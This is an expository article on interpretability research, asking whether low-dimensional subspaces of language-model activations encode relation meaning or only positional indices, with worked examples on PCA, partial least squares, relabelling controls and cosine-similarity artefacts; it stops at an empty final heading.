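# Do linear subspaces of language-model activations encode semantic similarity or only positional indices? Controls and tests

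## Activations, subspaces and the kinds of position

Large language models turn each word of a text into a long list of numbers. Recent research has repeatedly found that a few directions in the space of these lists are enough to predict a word's position in the text, such as that it belongs to the second person introduced and to the third fact given about each person. It is less clear whether those directions encode only these ranks or also some of the text's meaning.

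The following text illustrates the question: "Paul works as a writer and serves as a doctor. He hates being a chef and dislikes being a judge. Bob works as a coach and serves as an editor. He hates being a guard and dislikes being a student." The lines about Bob follow an example in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026), the study that addresses this question most directly. If a researcher reduced the model's activations for each of Bob's four jobs to four numbers, "coach" might lie close to "editor" and far from "student". The order of the jobs could be the whole explanation, since "coach" and "editor" are next to each other in the list. But "works as" and "serves as" also mean nearly the same thing, which would explain the result equally well.

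In a stated fact such as "Bob works as a coach", Bob is the entity, *works as* is the relation and "coach" is the attribute.

### Activations and projections

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. Llama3-8B-Instruct, one of the two models in the 2026 study, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. The main analyses use layer 15, about halfway through the stack. In models of this kind, a token's activation can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. The activation of "coach" can therefore reflect the phrase "Bob works as a" and everything about Paul, but nothing about editing. Both explanations remain possible, because the words before "coach" contain the relation phrase and also enough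 information to count the people.

A linear projection is a matrix W that maps a long activation h to a short vector Wh. Each number in the short vector is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the long one. Take invented activations with only four numbers:

- coach: (3, 1, 2, 0)
- editor: (3, 2, −2, 1)
- student: (−1, 3, 2, 1)

Let W keep only the first two numbers. The projected vectors are (3, 1), (3, 2) and (−1, 3). The directions that W keeps span a subspace, here two dimensions out of four. A learned projection also keeps a subspace, but its weights are spread over all 4,096 numbers, and the directions it keeps need not line up with any single coordinate.

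Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way. It is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of their lengths, and it runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction). For the projected "coach" and "editor", the sum is 3×3 + 1×2 = 11 and the lengths are √10 and √13, which gives about 0.96. For "coach" and "student", the sum is −3 + 3, so the similarity is 0. In the original four dimensions, the similarities are 0.44 and 0.28. The projection widens the gap between the two pairs by discarding the numbers in which "coach" and "editor" differ most.

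This arithmetic does not establish what the two remaining numbers represent. The first is 3 for "coach" and "editor" and −1 for "student". It could encode whether an attribute comes early in Bob's list or, equally, whether Bob holds the job and does not object to it.

### Why a model needs labels

We have reason to expect something like a rank inside an activation because a language model has to track which things in a text go together, which is called binding. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the example of a text that says Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To say which city Bob lives in, knowing that the text mentions Alice, Bob, France and Thailand is not enough; the model has to tie each person to the right country. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) gives a visual counterpart, a red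 square beside a blue circle, which contains the same colours and shapes as a blue square beside a red circle. Since only the text states who lives where, the model cannot have stored the answer in its weights during training, so the binding has to be in the activations.

Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model attaches an abstract label, a binding ID, to both members of each pair. To answer a question about Bob, it retrieves the attribute whose label matches Bob's. They also propose that the model adds this label as a vector, so that the activation of attribute *a* in pair *k* is roughly *f*(*a*) + *b*(*k*), where *f* depends only on the word and *b* only on the pair. In a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, swapping the labels of two attributes cut accuracy on the original facts from about 99 per cent to 3 per cent or less, while random vectors of the same length had no effect.

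The formula uses *k* to number the pairs, but any set of distinguishable marks would work, and the marks would not have to follow the order of the text. Feng and Steinhardt found that the model confused two pairs when their labels were close together. On that reading, "coach" near "editor" could indicate that the model has trouble keeping them apart, rather than that they are similar in meaning.

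Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, interpret *k* as order of introduction. Their texts put objects in lettered boxes, such as coffee in Box Z and a stone in Box M, and they report a direction in the activations along which the boxes line up in the order they are introduced. Boxes with the same rank cluster together across texts, whatever their letters. They call this rank an ordering ID (here, ordering index). In a list with one object per box, the ordering index and the binding ID coincide. They differ in a text that mentions coffee and Box Z without relating them, because both still have a rank but no relation binds them. The rank was almost as easy to read from the activations in such texts, so the direction seems to encode mainly order, and at most a little about whether a relation exists.

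Besides the entity index (Bob is entity 2), the 2026 study assigns a relation index, which numbers each type of relation by the order in which the text introduces it. The study reports a subspace, the Cell-based Binding Representation (CBR), in which attributes form a grid by entity index and relation index. In the text about Paul and Bob, "coach" belongs to the cell for entity 2 and relation 1, and "student" to the cell for entity 2 and relation 4.

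### What "position" can mean

Papers in this area use "position" for at least four quantities, which ordinary texts tend to move together.

Token position is the count of tokens from the start of the text. An ordering index is an item's rank among items of one kind. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes it as marking whether an item is the first or second of its type, regardless of which word it is. In 2024, Dai and colleagues put "I will find out that" in front of a list, which raises every token position but leaves every ordering index unchanged. A subspace unaffected by such a prefix therefore does not encode a plain token count. It may still be wholly positional, because the ordering index is also a kind of position, so this test does not show that the subspace encodes meaning.

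The relation index ranks the four relation types by the order in which the text first introduces them, here in Paul's sentences. If the sentence about Bob hating being a guard came before the one about him working as a coach, "guard" would be first in Bob's list but would still have relation index 3. An attribute's rank in a person's list matches its relation index only if every person's facts follow the same order.

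The distance between mentions is a separate quantity. A text can mention where a window was crafted, then discuss a glass and a keyboard before mentioning where the window was designed. Dai and colleagues built texts like this for the 2026 study. The window is still the first entity and *designed in* is still the second relation, but the reader has to look further back to connect them.

The last kind of position is the number of the clause, sentence or fact. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, index whole groups, so that in "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" both Ann and pie belong to group 2. The number of a fact and the rank of a name usually agree but can differ. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, separates them with the text "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear." Carol is the third name but the subject of the second fact. In 96 to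 99 per cent of cases across three models, the activation after a question about such a person was closer to the typical activation for the fact's number than to the one for the name's rank. This result does not carry over directly to the CBR study, because Zhou measured the last token of the question and the CBR study fits its subspace to attribute tokens inside the text. It does show that the claim that a model uses order is incomplete unless it specifies which items are being counted.

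### What "semantic" can mean

Semantic similarity can also refer to more than one thing. It can refer to the meaning of the attribute words. A writer and an editor do similar work, a guard and a coach less so, and this would hold in any text that mentioned them. It can also refer to the meaning of the relation, which is what the text says about Bob and the job. That would stay the same if we replaced "coach" and "editor" with "driver" and "chef". The question about the CBR subspace is about the meaning of the relation.

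Similar tone is easily mistaken for a similar relation. "Hates being" and "dislikes being" express nearly the same relation, and both are negative. A current job and a dream job may both sound cheerful, but one is a fact and the other is a wish. A subspace that sorted attributes only into pleasant and unpleasant would put these two jobs together, and someone who had only the sentences about Bob could not distinguish it from a subspace that represents relations.

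A text can link an attribute to someone without asserting that they actually have it, as when it says that someone hates the idea of being a guard. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) studies an index for what it calls the discourse space in which an attribute is valid, roughly the setting in which the text asserts it, such as the actual world or somebody's beliefs. This index is distinct from the entity, the entity's rank and the attribute, and it fits poorly under either "semantic" or "positional".

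Set out for Bob's four jobs, with words standing in for tokens, the candidates look like this:

| | coach | editor | guard | student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token position | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
| Words since the last mention of Bob ("Bob" or "he") | 4 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Sentence number | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Entity index | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Relation index | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Relation meaning | job held | job held | disliked job | disliked job |
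| Tone | neutral | neutral | negative | negative |

Five of the seven rows predict that "coach" will lie nearer to "editor" than to "student", so that result would do little to distinguish them. The entity index makes no prediction, and distance from the last mention would pair "coach" with "guard". "Editor" and "guard" are a more useful pair, because they are neighbours by token position and relation index but differ in relation meaning. However, they also differ in tone and are separated by a full stop, so a gap between them would be evidence against a pure, evenly spaced rank but would not establish that the subspace represents relation meaning.

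### How both answers can be true

"Semantic or positional" therefore stands for several questions, and more than one of them can be answered yes. For example, the four jobs might take the values 1.0, 1.4, 3.2 and 3.6 along a single direction in the subspace. These invented values have the same order as the relation index, and a straight-line fit from them to the ranks 1, 2, 3 and 4 accounts for 92 per cent of the variance, so a researcher testing for an index would report a success. But the spacing also reflects how similar the relations are, since the gap is 0.4 within each pair of similar relations and 1.8 between the pairs. Meaning could also occupy a separate direction from the index, because a projection to four or five dimensions has room for both.

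Evidence about how models retrieve facts gives some reason to take mixtures seriously. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that in lists of 20 groups, a purely positional mechanism governed the answer near the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20 per cent of the behaviour in the middle, where the model relied more on the word in the question and on a direct pointer to the answer word. Both track word identity, though, and a mechanism can recognise "pie" without representing that pie resembles cake. The finding therefore makes a purely positional account of retrieval unlikely in long lists, but it is not evidence about whether the model represents relation meaning.

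### Reading beliefs from a subspace

The distinction matters in practice to anyone who wants to read off what a model takes to be true, for example to check whether its answer agrees with its internal state. "Belief" is a term of convenience in this literature. Feng and Steinhardt say that a model believes a context when its answers agree with that context, and they explicitly do not claim that this resembles human belief.

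For some purposes, such a reader needs only an index. Dai and colleagues (2026) test this on a text in which a nurse lives in Singapore, a CEO lives in Canada, the person in Singapore is male and the person in Canada is female. Reading the entity index from the activation of "female" gives 2, and entity 2 in the text is the CEO. The method was right about 95 per cent of the time, with almost no difference between texts labelled "pro" and "anti" with respect to the stereotype. It does not require the subspace to represent what a CEO is.

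Other uses depend on the answer. If the subspace holds only ranks, seeing "coach" beside "editor" is not evidence that the model represents both as jobs Bob holds, because any two neighbouring facts would appear side by side. If relation meaning shifts the positions, two attributes in similar relations may have similar index readings, and a monitor built to read only ranks may assign one fact's place to the other.

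An accurate probe, a simple model trained to predict a label from activations, does not rule out either error. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) cites earlier work by Shai and others on a small transformer trained on a random process with three hidden states. The ideal belief, the probability of each state given the symbols so far, has an exact formula in this setting. Linear probes recovered it almost perfectly, but the earlier work did not test whether the directions they found affected the output. Bogdan and Lindsey found that models can leave decodable information unused for a particular purpose. In the models they tested, the tokens describing one character also carry the previous character's traits, in a largely separate set of directions. The models use this second copy to work out who came after whom. When asked for the name of the tall character, they rely on the copy in that character's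 own tokens, although a linear probe can read the answer from either.

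## Fitting a subspace to indices, and what decoding accuracy shows

The 2024 ordering direction and the 2026 CBR grid both come from standard statistical methods for reducing long vectors to a few numbers. One kind of method uses only the activations, while the other also uses the indices the researcher hopes to find, and this difference affects how much a good fit can show.

### Principal components

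Principal component analysis (PCA) starts from a table of activations, H, with one row per token and one column per coordinate, after subtracting each column's mean. Projecting every row onto a unit vector v gives a list of numbers, Hv. The first principal component is the direction along which these numbers vary most:

v₁ = the unit vector v that maximises Var(Hv)

The second component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. The factorisation H = UΣVᵀ gives all of these directions as the columns of V, in order of decreasing variance. The calculation does not use labels for token position, so if ranks line up along the first component, order must be among the largest sources of variation in those activations.

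In 2024, Dai and colleagues applied PCA to activations from 1,000 of their texts about boxes. Each text had seven boxes and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box Z contains the", and they used the activation of the letter in that sentence. In Llama2-7B, PCA found the ordering direction in the middle layers, most clearly around layer 8. In other layers, the ranks were not clearly separated. Results were similar for Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5 and Pythia, and also with independent component analysis (ICA), which separates statistically independent signals instead of ranking directions by variance.

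The study does not explain why PCA exposes the order. Part of the reason may be that the texts all follow one template, so rank is one of the few things besides the letters and objects that differ between activations. Ordinary prose would have many more sources of variance. The uniform template is an advantage for the question of meaning. Every fact in a text states the same relation, *is in*, so differences in relation meaning cannot have produced the ordering. The study lists the relation's influence on the subspace as unanalysed.

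### Partial least squares

Partial least squares (PLS) regression uses the labels from the beginning. Let Y be the table of labels, with one column for the entity index and one for the relation index, again with the means subtracted. The first step finds a unit vector w in activation space and a unit weighting c of the label columns that maximise

cov(Hw, Yc)

The projected values t = Hw are the first component. The method then subtracts from H whatever a straight-line fit on t predicts, and repeats the search on the remainder. After k steps, an ordinary regression predicts Y from the k components. The directions found at each step make up the projection matrix W.

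With a single label y, the covariance equals the correlation between Hw and y, times the standard deviation of Hw, times that of y. The last factor does not depend on w. PLS therefore favours directions that follow the label and also vary a good deal, whereas PCA maximises the variation alone. An invented example with two-number activations for Bob's four jobs shows how far the two can diverge:

| | First number | Second number | Rank |
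|---|---|---|---|
| coach | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| editor | −4 | −1 | 2 |
| guard | −4 | 1 | 3 |
| student | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The first number has a variance of 16 and the second a variance of 5, so the first principal component is the first number, which is uncorrelated with rank. PLS instead returns the second number, which has a covariance of 2.5 with rank and predicts it exactly. The second number would rise this way from "coach" to "student" if it were a counter, but also if it measured how much Bob dislikes the job.

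In the 2024 texts, the first principal component and the first PLS direction each predicted the rank with a score close to one.

The usual score for such predictions is R², which is 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared deviations from the mean. Perfect prediction gives an R² of 1, and always predicting the mean gives 0. For a relation index that takes the values 1 to 4 equally often, an R² of 0.95 means a typical error of a quarter of a step.

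### The stories and the fit

For the 2026 study, Dai and colleagues generated texts in five domains from small vocabularies of single-token words: 47 names, 51 objects, 20 cities, 16 jobs and 23 countries.

| Domain | Entities | Attributes | Relation types 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | objects | countries | manufactured in, designed in, exported to, banned in |
| City | names | cities | born in, lives in, loves, dislikes |
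| Job | names | jobs | current job, dream job, previous job, disliked job |
| Relation | names | names | spouse, child, teacher, boss |
| Object | names | objects | created, bought, sold, favourite |

For each text, they drew three entities and twelve attributes and put them in a table with a row for each entity and a column for each of four relations. They turned the table into template sentences, then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the sentences as a short story that kept the facts. Each domain has 1,000 stories. In one job story, Sean is a guard, hopes to be a builder, used to be a student and disliked being a chef. Luke is a coach, hopes to be an actor, used to be a judge and dislikes being an artist. The third person, Sam, also has four jobs. "Judge" is labeled [2, 3] because it belongs to the second entity and the third relation.

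The question could concern two kinds of meaning, and the way words are drawn already rules out one of them, the meaning of the attribute words. Each job story uses 12 of the 16 available jobs, and a word such as "chef" can fall into any cell. The word's meaning therefore does not predict its index, so a successful fit cannot come from that meaning.

If the fit includes every attribute, each domain supplies 12,000 activations from Llama3-8B-Instruct and 12,000 from Qwen3-8B, the other model in the study. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, but its activations are the same length as Llama's. PLS predicted both indices almost perfectly from a few components, with accuracy levelling off at about two to five. The signal was strongest between layers 10 and 20, with layer 15 at or near the peak. A plot of the attributes on the first two components shows the CBR grid, with entities along one direction and relation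 types along another.

A fit with thousands of adjustable weights can score well even when the data contain no real pattern. To check for this, the study repeated the fits with random indices in place of the true ones, but it plots the results without stating values. By a rough calculation, an unrestricted linear regression with 4,096 inputs and 12,000 rows should reach an R² of about 0.34 on labels unrelated to the activations. PLS with a few components cannot exceed the unrestricted fit on the same data, so flexibility alone does not explain scores near 1. The paper does not state whether it computed those scores on stories outside the fit. However, projections fitted to one version of the stories also predicted the indices in shuffled versions with an R² of about 0.8, so memorising particular stories is unlikely to be the main explanation.

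Random labels break every connection between the label and the text at once. If the true index correlates with sentence number, relation meaning and tone, the gap between the true and random fits does not show which of them the fit relied on. Control tasks, which give each word a fixed random label, test for memorisation more strictly but have the same limitation.

### Relabelling the indices

Labelling the cells 1, 2, 3 and 4 assumes equal steps between neighbours. Dai and colleagues tested this assumption by refitting with three other rising sequences, (1, 3, 9, 27), (1, 4.64, 21.54, 100) and (1, 5, 30, 100). PLS also predicted these labels successfully, though it scored slightly higher on the original integers. They conclude that the activations preserve the order of the cells but not exact numbers.

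The result shows that the fit tolerates very uneven labels, but it is weaker evidence that the model represents order. If the four relation types lay at equal intervals along a single line, the best linear prediction of the labels 1, 3, 9, 27 would have an R² of 0.84, and that of 1, 4.64, 21.54, 100 would have an R² of 0.76. Any score well above these values would mean that the relation types also differ in other directions.

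Suppose the model has four distinct tags in no order, placed like the corners of a tetrahedron. A linear function can take any four values at those corners, so every relabelling would succeed, including the three that the study tried.

Scrambled labels would distinguish an ordered line from a set of unordered tags. The labels 3, 1, 4, 2 have zero correlation with 1, 2, 3, 4, so an ordered line would give an R² of 0, while unordered tags would still give 1. The study reports only increasing sequences. The small advantage of the integers is some evidence for a roughly even scale, but the relabelling test is also compatible with unordered tags or a mixture of the two.

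The number of components also does not show whether the indices are encoded as ordered scales or unordered tags. Two ordered scales, one for entities and one for relations, need two dimensions. Three unordered entity tags span two dimensions and four unordered relation tags span three more, for a total of five. The study's range of two to five components covers both possibilities, and even if the tags are unordered, PLS could recover the integer labels from two well-chosen directions among the five.

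The 2024 result fills part of this gap for entities. PCA uses no labels, and the activations still fell in order of rank, although in different models and at the query token instead of the attribute. For relation types, the published plots use PLS directions, which are fitted to ordered labels, so an orderly arrangement along them is partly a result of the fitting.

### Relation order and relation meaning

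The relation axis may consist of tags, so it matters what they stand for. Every story the paper prints from the main dataset introduces the relation types in the order given in the table of domains above. The job stories give the current job first, then the dream job, the previous job and the disliked job. In the job domain, relation index 3 then always means "previous job" and index 4 "disliked job".

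This is an inference from the printed samples. The paper describes the order of introduction as controlled, but it does not state that the order is the same in all 5,000 stories, and GPT-4o-mini may have moved some facts. Checking the released stories would show how often the order varies.

As far as the pattern holds, each meaning has a fixed index: current job is 1, dream job is 2, previous job is 3 and disliked job is 4. PLS would therefore predict the relation index perfectly both from a model that counts relation types and from one that keeps no count but marks each attribute with the meaning of the phrase that introduces it. Adding stories, layers or components would not help distinguish the two models, because no story contains a case on which they differ. The second model is plausible because a phrase such as "previously worked as a" comes directly before "judge".

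One of Dai and colleagues' experiments shows how coinciding labels affect a fit. They built 13 variants of the stories in which each entity has only some of the four relations. In the simplest variant, the first entity has only relation 1, the second only relation 2, and the third has relations 3 and 4. The relation index then determines the entity index, and a single component was enough for a high R² on both. A projection fitted to one of the richest variants, where the two indices vary separately, did not transfer directly to the simplest ones, but it worked well when they decoded only the relation index. They attribute this to the entity index being redundant. Relation index and relation meaning appear to be redundant in the same way, but the printed examples include no variant in which those two vary separately.

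The 13 variants rule out one simple positional explanation, that the relation axis encodes a count of facts since the last name. In one story, the first fact about a man named Rick is that he is fond of the city of Perm. Such a count would give 1 for "Perm", but its relation index is 3 because the text has already introduced birthplaces and places of residence. PLS still recovered the indices across the variants with an R² of around 0.95. A separate tag for each slot in the text could still explain a good fit within one variant, since each variant has a fixed layout, but it would not easily explain why projections also transferred well between most variants.

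The variants also show that no dataset can fully separate relation index from relation meaning. The stories word the same relation differently. In one city story, Brad "has a fondness for" London, Gary "adores" Chicago and James is "passionate about" Atlanta. To give all three cities the same relation index when the facts appear in different places across texts, a model has to classify the three phrases as the same type of relation. It must therefore process some of the relation's meaning before it assigns the index. The subspace could still contain only the index, without the meaning used to assign it.

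The grid shape adds little to the case for indices, because it can appear whether the relation vector represents a rank or a meaning. A grid appears whenever an activation is roughly the sum of an entity vector and a relation vector, since the step from relation 1 to relation 3 is then the same for every entity. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* reports this additive structure in a two-layer model trained on a synthetic retrieval task, where the first layer writes an approximately additive address for the entity and relation of each fact.

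### What the entity index can show

Decoding accuracy is more informative for the entity index. The study draws names at random, so Sean can be the first person in one story and the third in another, and the name doesn't predict the index. The same applies to boots and radios in the country domain. When PLS recovers the entity index, it must be using something about where the entity comes in the text.

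A smaller concern is that the wording of the stories signals the order of the entities. In all five domains, the paper's sample story introduces the third entity with "Lastly", and the second often follows "Meanwhile", "Similarly" or "Nearby". A probe could in principle detect traces of these words even if the activations contained no count of people. Before GPT-4o-mini revised them, the template sentences contained no such words, and Dai and colleagues found a similar grid for those, so the cues are not necessary for the result.

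They also found the grid when they gave the models the original tables. A row such as "Luke coach actor judge artist" has no phrase like "dreams of becoming" before "actor", so the model can tell that "actor" is the dream job only by matching its place in the row to the column headings. The model must therefore have positional information at some point in the computation. But it may already have looked up the heading by the middle layers, so the activation of "actor" there could contain its place in the row, the meaning "dream job", or both.

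Dai and colleagues ran a test on Re-DocRED, a collection of real documents with marked relations, used to test relation extraction. The writers of these documents followed no fixed table, so the order of the relations might not be linked to their meaning. Dai and colleagues numbered the relations in each document by order of introduction, fitted the projection on the training documents and tested it on others. They compared the 50 test documents most similar to the training set with 50 of middling similarity and the 50 least similar, and found that R² rose with similarity.

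They read this as a sign that the CBR signal exists in real text when the context resembles the training examples. But the projection may instead have learned to associate particular relations with particular indices, such as "date of birth means 1". The example they print is a biography of an American politician that gives his date of birth, then his nationality, his party and the chamber he sat in. Biographies often follow roughly that order, and similar documents are likely to introduce similar relations in similar places, so such a projection would also do best on them. Ranking documents by overall similarity does not distinguish the two readings, but comparing documents that contain the same relations in different orders would.

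### Splitting the space without labels

The subspace PLS finds depends on the labels it is given, so a method without labels might avoid this dependence. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divide the whole activation space into separate subspaces using only the activations. PCA also needs no labels, but it only ranks individual directions by variance and does not indicate which belong together.

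Their method, neighbour distance minimisation, relies on the observation that many features exclude one another. If the previous word is "the", it is not any other word. A subspace that holds only the previous word should therefore contain tight groups of points, so that each point has a close neighbour. A subspace that mixes half of that information with half of something else will be more evenly filled, and neighbours will be further apart. The procedure learns a matrix R that rotates or reflects the space, cuts the resulting coordinates into blocks, and adjusts R to minimise

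(1/N) Σₛ Σₙ dist(ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾, nearest neighbour of ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾), subject to RᵀR = I

where ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾ is the part of the *n*th rotated activation that falls in block *s*, and N is the number of activations. It begins with small blocks of equal size. During training it measures the mutual information between pairs of blocks, that is, how much one reveals about the other, and merges any pair above a threshold. The aim is a set of subspaces that are as independent of one another as possible.

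Huang and Hahn first tested the method on an artificial case with a known answer. They compressed two groups of 20 features into 12 dimensions, and the method recovered two cleanly separated blocks of six dimensions. They then applied it to GPT-2 Small. To interpret a block, they took one token, searched about a million stored activations for those pointing in nearly the same direction within that block, and looked at what the matching texts had in common. For one occurrence of the word "a", the matches in one block were other instances of "a". The matches in a second block shared the preceding word, "under", those in a third came from around the 118th token of their texts, and those in a fourth came from texts about licences and permission. These four blocks kept the same roles for other inputs.

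They also compared the method with PCA on parts of GPT-2's computation that earlier research had already mapped. For a known piece of information, such as the previous word, they replaced the contents of one block at a time and measured how concentrated the effect was in a few blocks. The score runs from 0 (evenly spread) to nearly 1 (fully concentrated), and they consider values above 0.6 satisfactory. Over five tests, their method averaged 0.71, the better of two PCA versions averaged 0.38, and a random division averaged 0.21. The directions of greatest variance are therefore often a poor guide to the separate pieces of information a model uses. This makes PCA's success on the 2024 texts look more like a result of those texts being uniform than a general rule.

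The GPT-2 result is good evidence that position and topic can occupy different subspaces of the same layer. It bears only indirectly on the CBR, because position here is a token count rather than an ordering index, and a topic such as licensing is broader than the relation between Luke and a job. The blocks started with at least 32 dimensions, so a two-dimensional grid could go unnoticed inside one of them. The method also requires its subspaces to be orthogonal, and some of the smaller ones had no clear interpretation.

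Running the method on the CBR stories would still not distinguish a relation's meaning from its index. The method separates pieces of information that vary independently in the data and merges those that predict each other. If "previous job" always comes third, the relation's meaning determines its index and vice versa, so the method has no statistical basis for placing them in different subspaces. Separating them requires texts in which the same relation appears at different indices, or in which neighbouring indices have relations of varying similarity.

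## Cosine similarity and random projections in a few dimensions

Even with texts that vary the similarity of neighbouring relations, a researcher must choose how to measure whether attributes lie close together and what to compare the result with. Dai and colleagues measure closeness with cosine similarity and compare the result with a random projection, which replaces the learned matrix with a same-sized matrix of random numbers. Both choices are common in this kind of research, but cosine values depend on how the researcher centres and scales the activations, and a random projection to four dimensions still preserves the structure of the full activation space, with a great deal of noise added.

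### Centring

Cosines depend on the origin, which may be a poor reference point for activations. Suppose four activations are each the sum of a shared vector of length 3 and an individual vector of length 1, with all five vectors at right angles to one another. Any two activations have a dot product of 9, and each has a squared length of 10, so their cosine is 0.9 even though their individual vectors are unrelated. Subtracting the mean of the four activations leaves the distances between them unchanged, but the dot products become −1/4 and the squared lengths 3/4, so every cosine becomes −1/3.

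The negative value is partly an artefact of centring. Centred vectors sum to zero, so they cannot all point in unrelated directions. For n vectors of equal length, the average cosine after centring is −1/(n − 1), which is −1/3 for Bob's four jobs and −0.09 for the twelve attributes of a whole story. If the mean comes from thousands of attributes in many stories, the cosine between unrelated pairs is close to 0.

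The choice of mean also affects what the cosines compare. Subtracting the mean of all attributes leaves Bob's entity index in the vectors for his four jobs, which makes them more similar. Subtracting the mean of Bob's jobs removes that index and leaves only the differences between the jobs.

In very few dimensions, centring can even create groups. Suppose a projection keeps a single number, an evenly spaced relation index, which places Bob's jobs at 1, 2, 3 and 4. All four numbers are positive, so every cosine is 1. Subtracting their mean of 2.5 gives −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The cosine is now 1 for "coach" and "editor" and for "guard" and "student", and −1 for every other pair. Although the projection encodes only rank, a table of these cosines would show two sharp blocks, which could be mistaken for a distinction between jobs Bob holds and jobs he dislikes.

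A second dimension weakens this effect but does not remove it. If the other number is the entity index, Bob's value is 0.5 once we centre the values for two people. The cosine is then 0.89 between "coach" and "editor", 0 between "editor" and "guard", and 0.89 between "guard" and "student", although the three steps are equally long. The cosines divide the words at the mean, regardless of where the meaning changes. Distances would show the even spacing, so they are a useful check on any block pattern in the cosines.

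### Uneven activation spaces

Real activations share a large common component. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) averaged the cosines between activations of words sampled at random from different contexts. In GPT-2 the average was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. Researchers call this anisotropy, which means that the vectors lie in a narrow cone instead of pointing equally in all directions.

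A cosine of 0.95 between two uses of the same word would therefore indicate strong similarity if random words averaged 0, but less similarity than between typical random words if they averaged 0.99. Ethayarajh corrects for this by subtracting the random-word average at each layer. This shifts the cosines but leaves them compressed into a narrow range. In the example with a common part of length 3, two activations whose individual parts have cosine c have an overall cosine of (9 + c)/10, so a difference of 1 in c changes the overall cosine by only 0.1.

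*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measures the common part directly. It compares the length of the overall mean with the distance from that mean to each distinct token's average activation. In GPT-2, the typical distance is around 0.8 of the mean's length in the early and middle layers and 0.3 in the last. In the more recent Gemma-2, it settles around 0.6 to 0.7 in the deeper layers. If the tokens' deviations from the mean are unrelated to each other, a ratio of r implies a typical cosine of about 1/(1 + r²). That gives 0.61 for a ratio of 0.8 and 0.92 for 0.3, broadly in line with Ethayarajh's measurements.

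*Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an extreme case in Mamba, a type of model that compresses the text it has read into a running state. The final states for ten sentences on unrelated topics, such as cats, quantum mechanics and pizza, had an average pairwise cosine of 0.9999. Averaging the same model's outputs over all the tokens in each sentence instead gave a mean cosine of 0.453, with clear variation between pairs.

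Subtracting the mean does not always solve the problem, because a few coordinates may also vary far more than the others. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine into the contributions of individual coordinates, uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖‖v‖), and averaged them over 500,000 random token pairs. In two layers of XLNet, a 2019 language model, one of the 768 coordinates supplied more than 99 per cent of the average cosine. They then removed such coordinates and compared the new cosines with the originals. In the next-to-last layer of BERT, another early model, the cosines computed without one coordinate explained less than 5 per cent of the variance in the original ones. The effect was much weaker in early layers.

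These dominant coordinates responded especially to full stops and to the first token of the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, first tokens had an average cosine similarity above 0.99 with one another, compared with 0.62 for pairs of other tokens. Bob's jobs never come first in a text, so this effect does not apply to them, but it shows that cosine similarity, which researchers often use to compare meaning, can mostly reflect position. Setting the dominant coordinates to zero in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed those two models' predictions.

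Timkey and van Schijndel tested several corrections by comparing the resulting cosines with human similarity ratings for 4,577 word pairs. Standardisation, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, worked best. Subtracting the mean alone helped in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates still accounted for most of the variation.

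Single coordinates may be less of a problem in newer models. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) centred the activations of several models and found that the largest coordinate held about 9 per cent of the variance on average, and the top five about 19 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable with those of 2021, which are shares of the uncentred cosine. Variance can also concentrate in directions that combine many coordinates. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) examined 21 models on sentences in ten languages. In the base version of Qwen3-8B, random activations had an average cosine of 0.99, and two principal components held 98 per cent of the variance at the layer where one of the measures compared peaked.

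Holmström and colleagues found little information about a text's language in those two directions. In a band of the model's layers, a probe restricted to the top components identified the language no better than chance, while a probe on the remaining directions was right 96 to 99 per cent of the time. If the attributes in the CBR stories show a similar concentration, the full-space cosines for Qwen3-8B would mainly describe two directions that might have nothing to do with relations, even after centring. This would need checking on the stories themselves, because the attributes are a much narrower set of tokens than general multilingual text.

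Anisotropy need not be a defect in the models. Holmström and colleagues found that, of the model families they compared, the two that best transferred skills from English to other languages were also the most anisotropic. They also cite earlier findings that anisotropy has little effect on clustering sentences, and that making activations less even during fine-tuning can improve performance. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) reports anisotropy in transformers trained on data other than text, studies it in untrained layers, and links it to attention focusing sharply on a few tokens.

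A component common to all the activations affects some measures more than others. One of Holmström and colleagues' measures depends only on which activations are nearest neighbours, and centring changed it by an average of just 0.003. Subtracting a common component can change every cosine a lot while mostly preserving their order. A heatmap of absolute cosines is affected more, because its colours depend on the level and range of the values.

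Word frequency also affects cosine similarity. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found that cosines in BERT understate the similarity of frequent words compared with human judgements. If "student" is more common than "judge", that alone could affect their cosines with the other jobs. Assigning words to relations at random and averaging over many texts would remove most of this effect.

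### Scaling the axes

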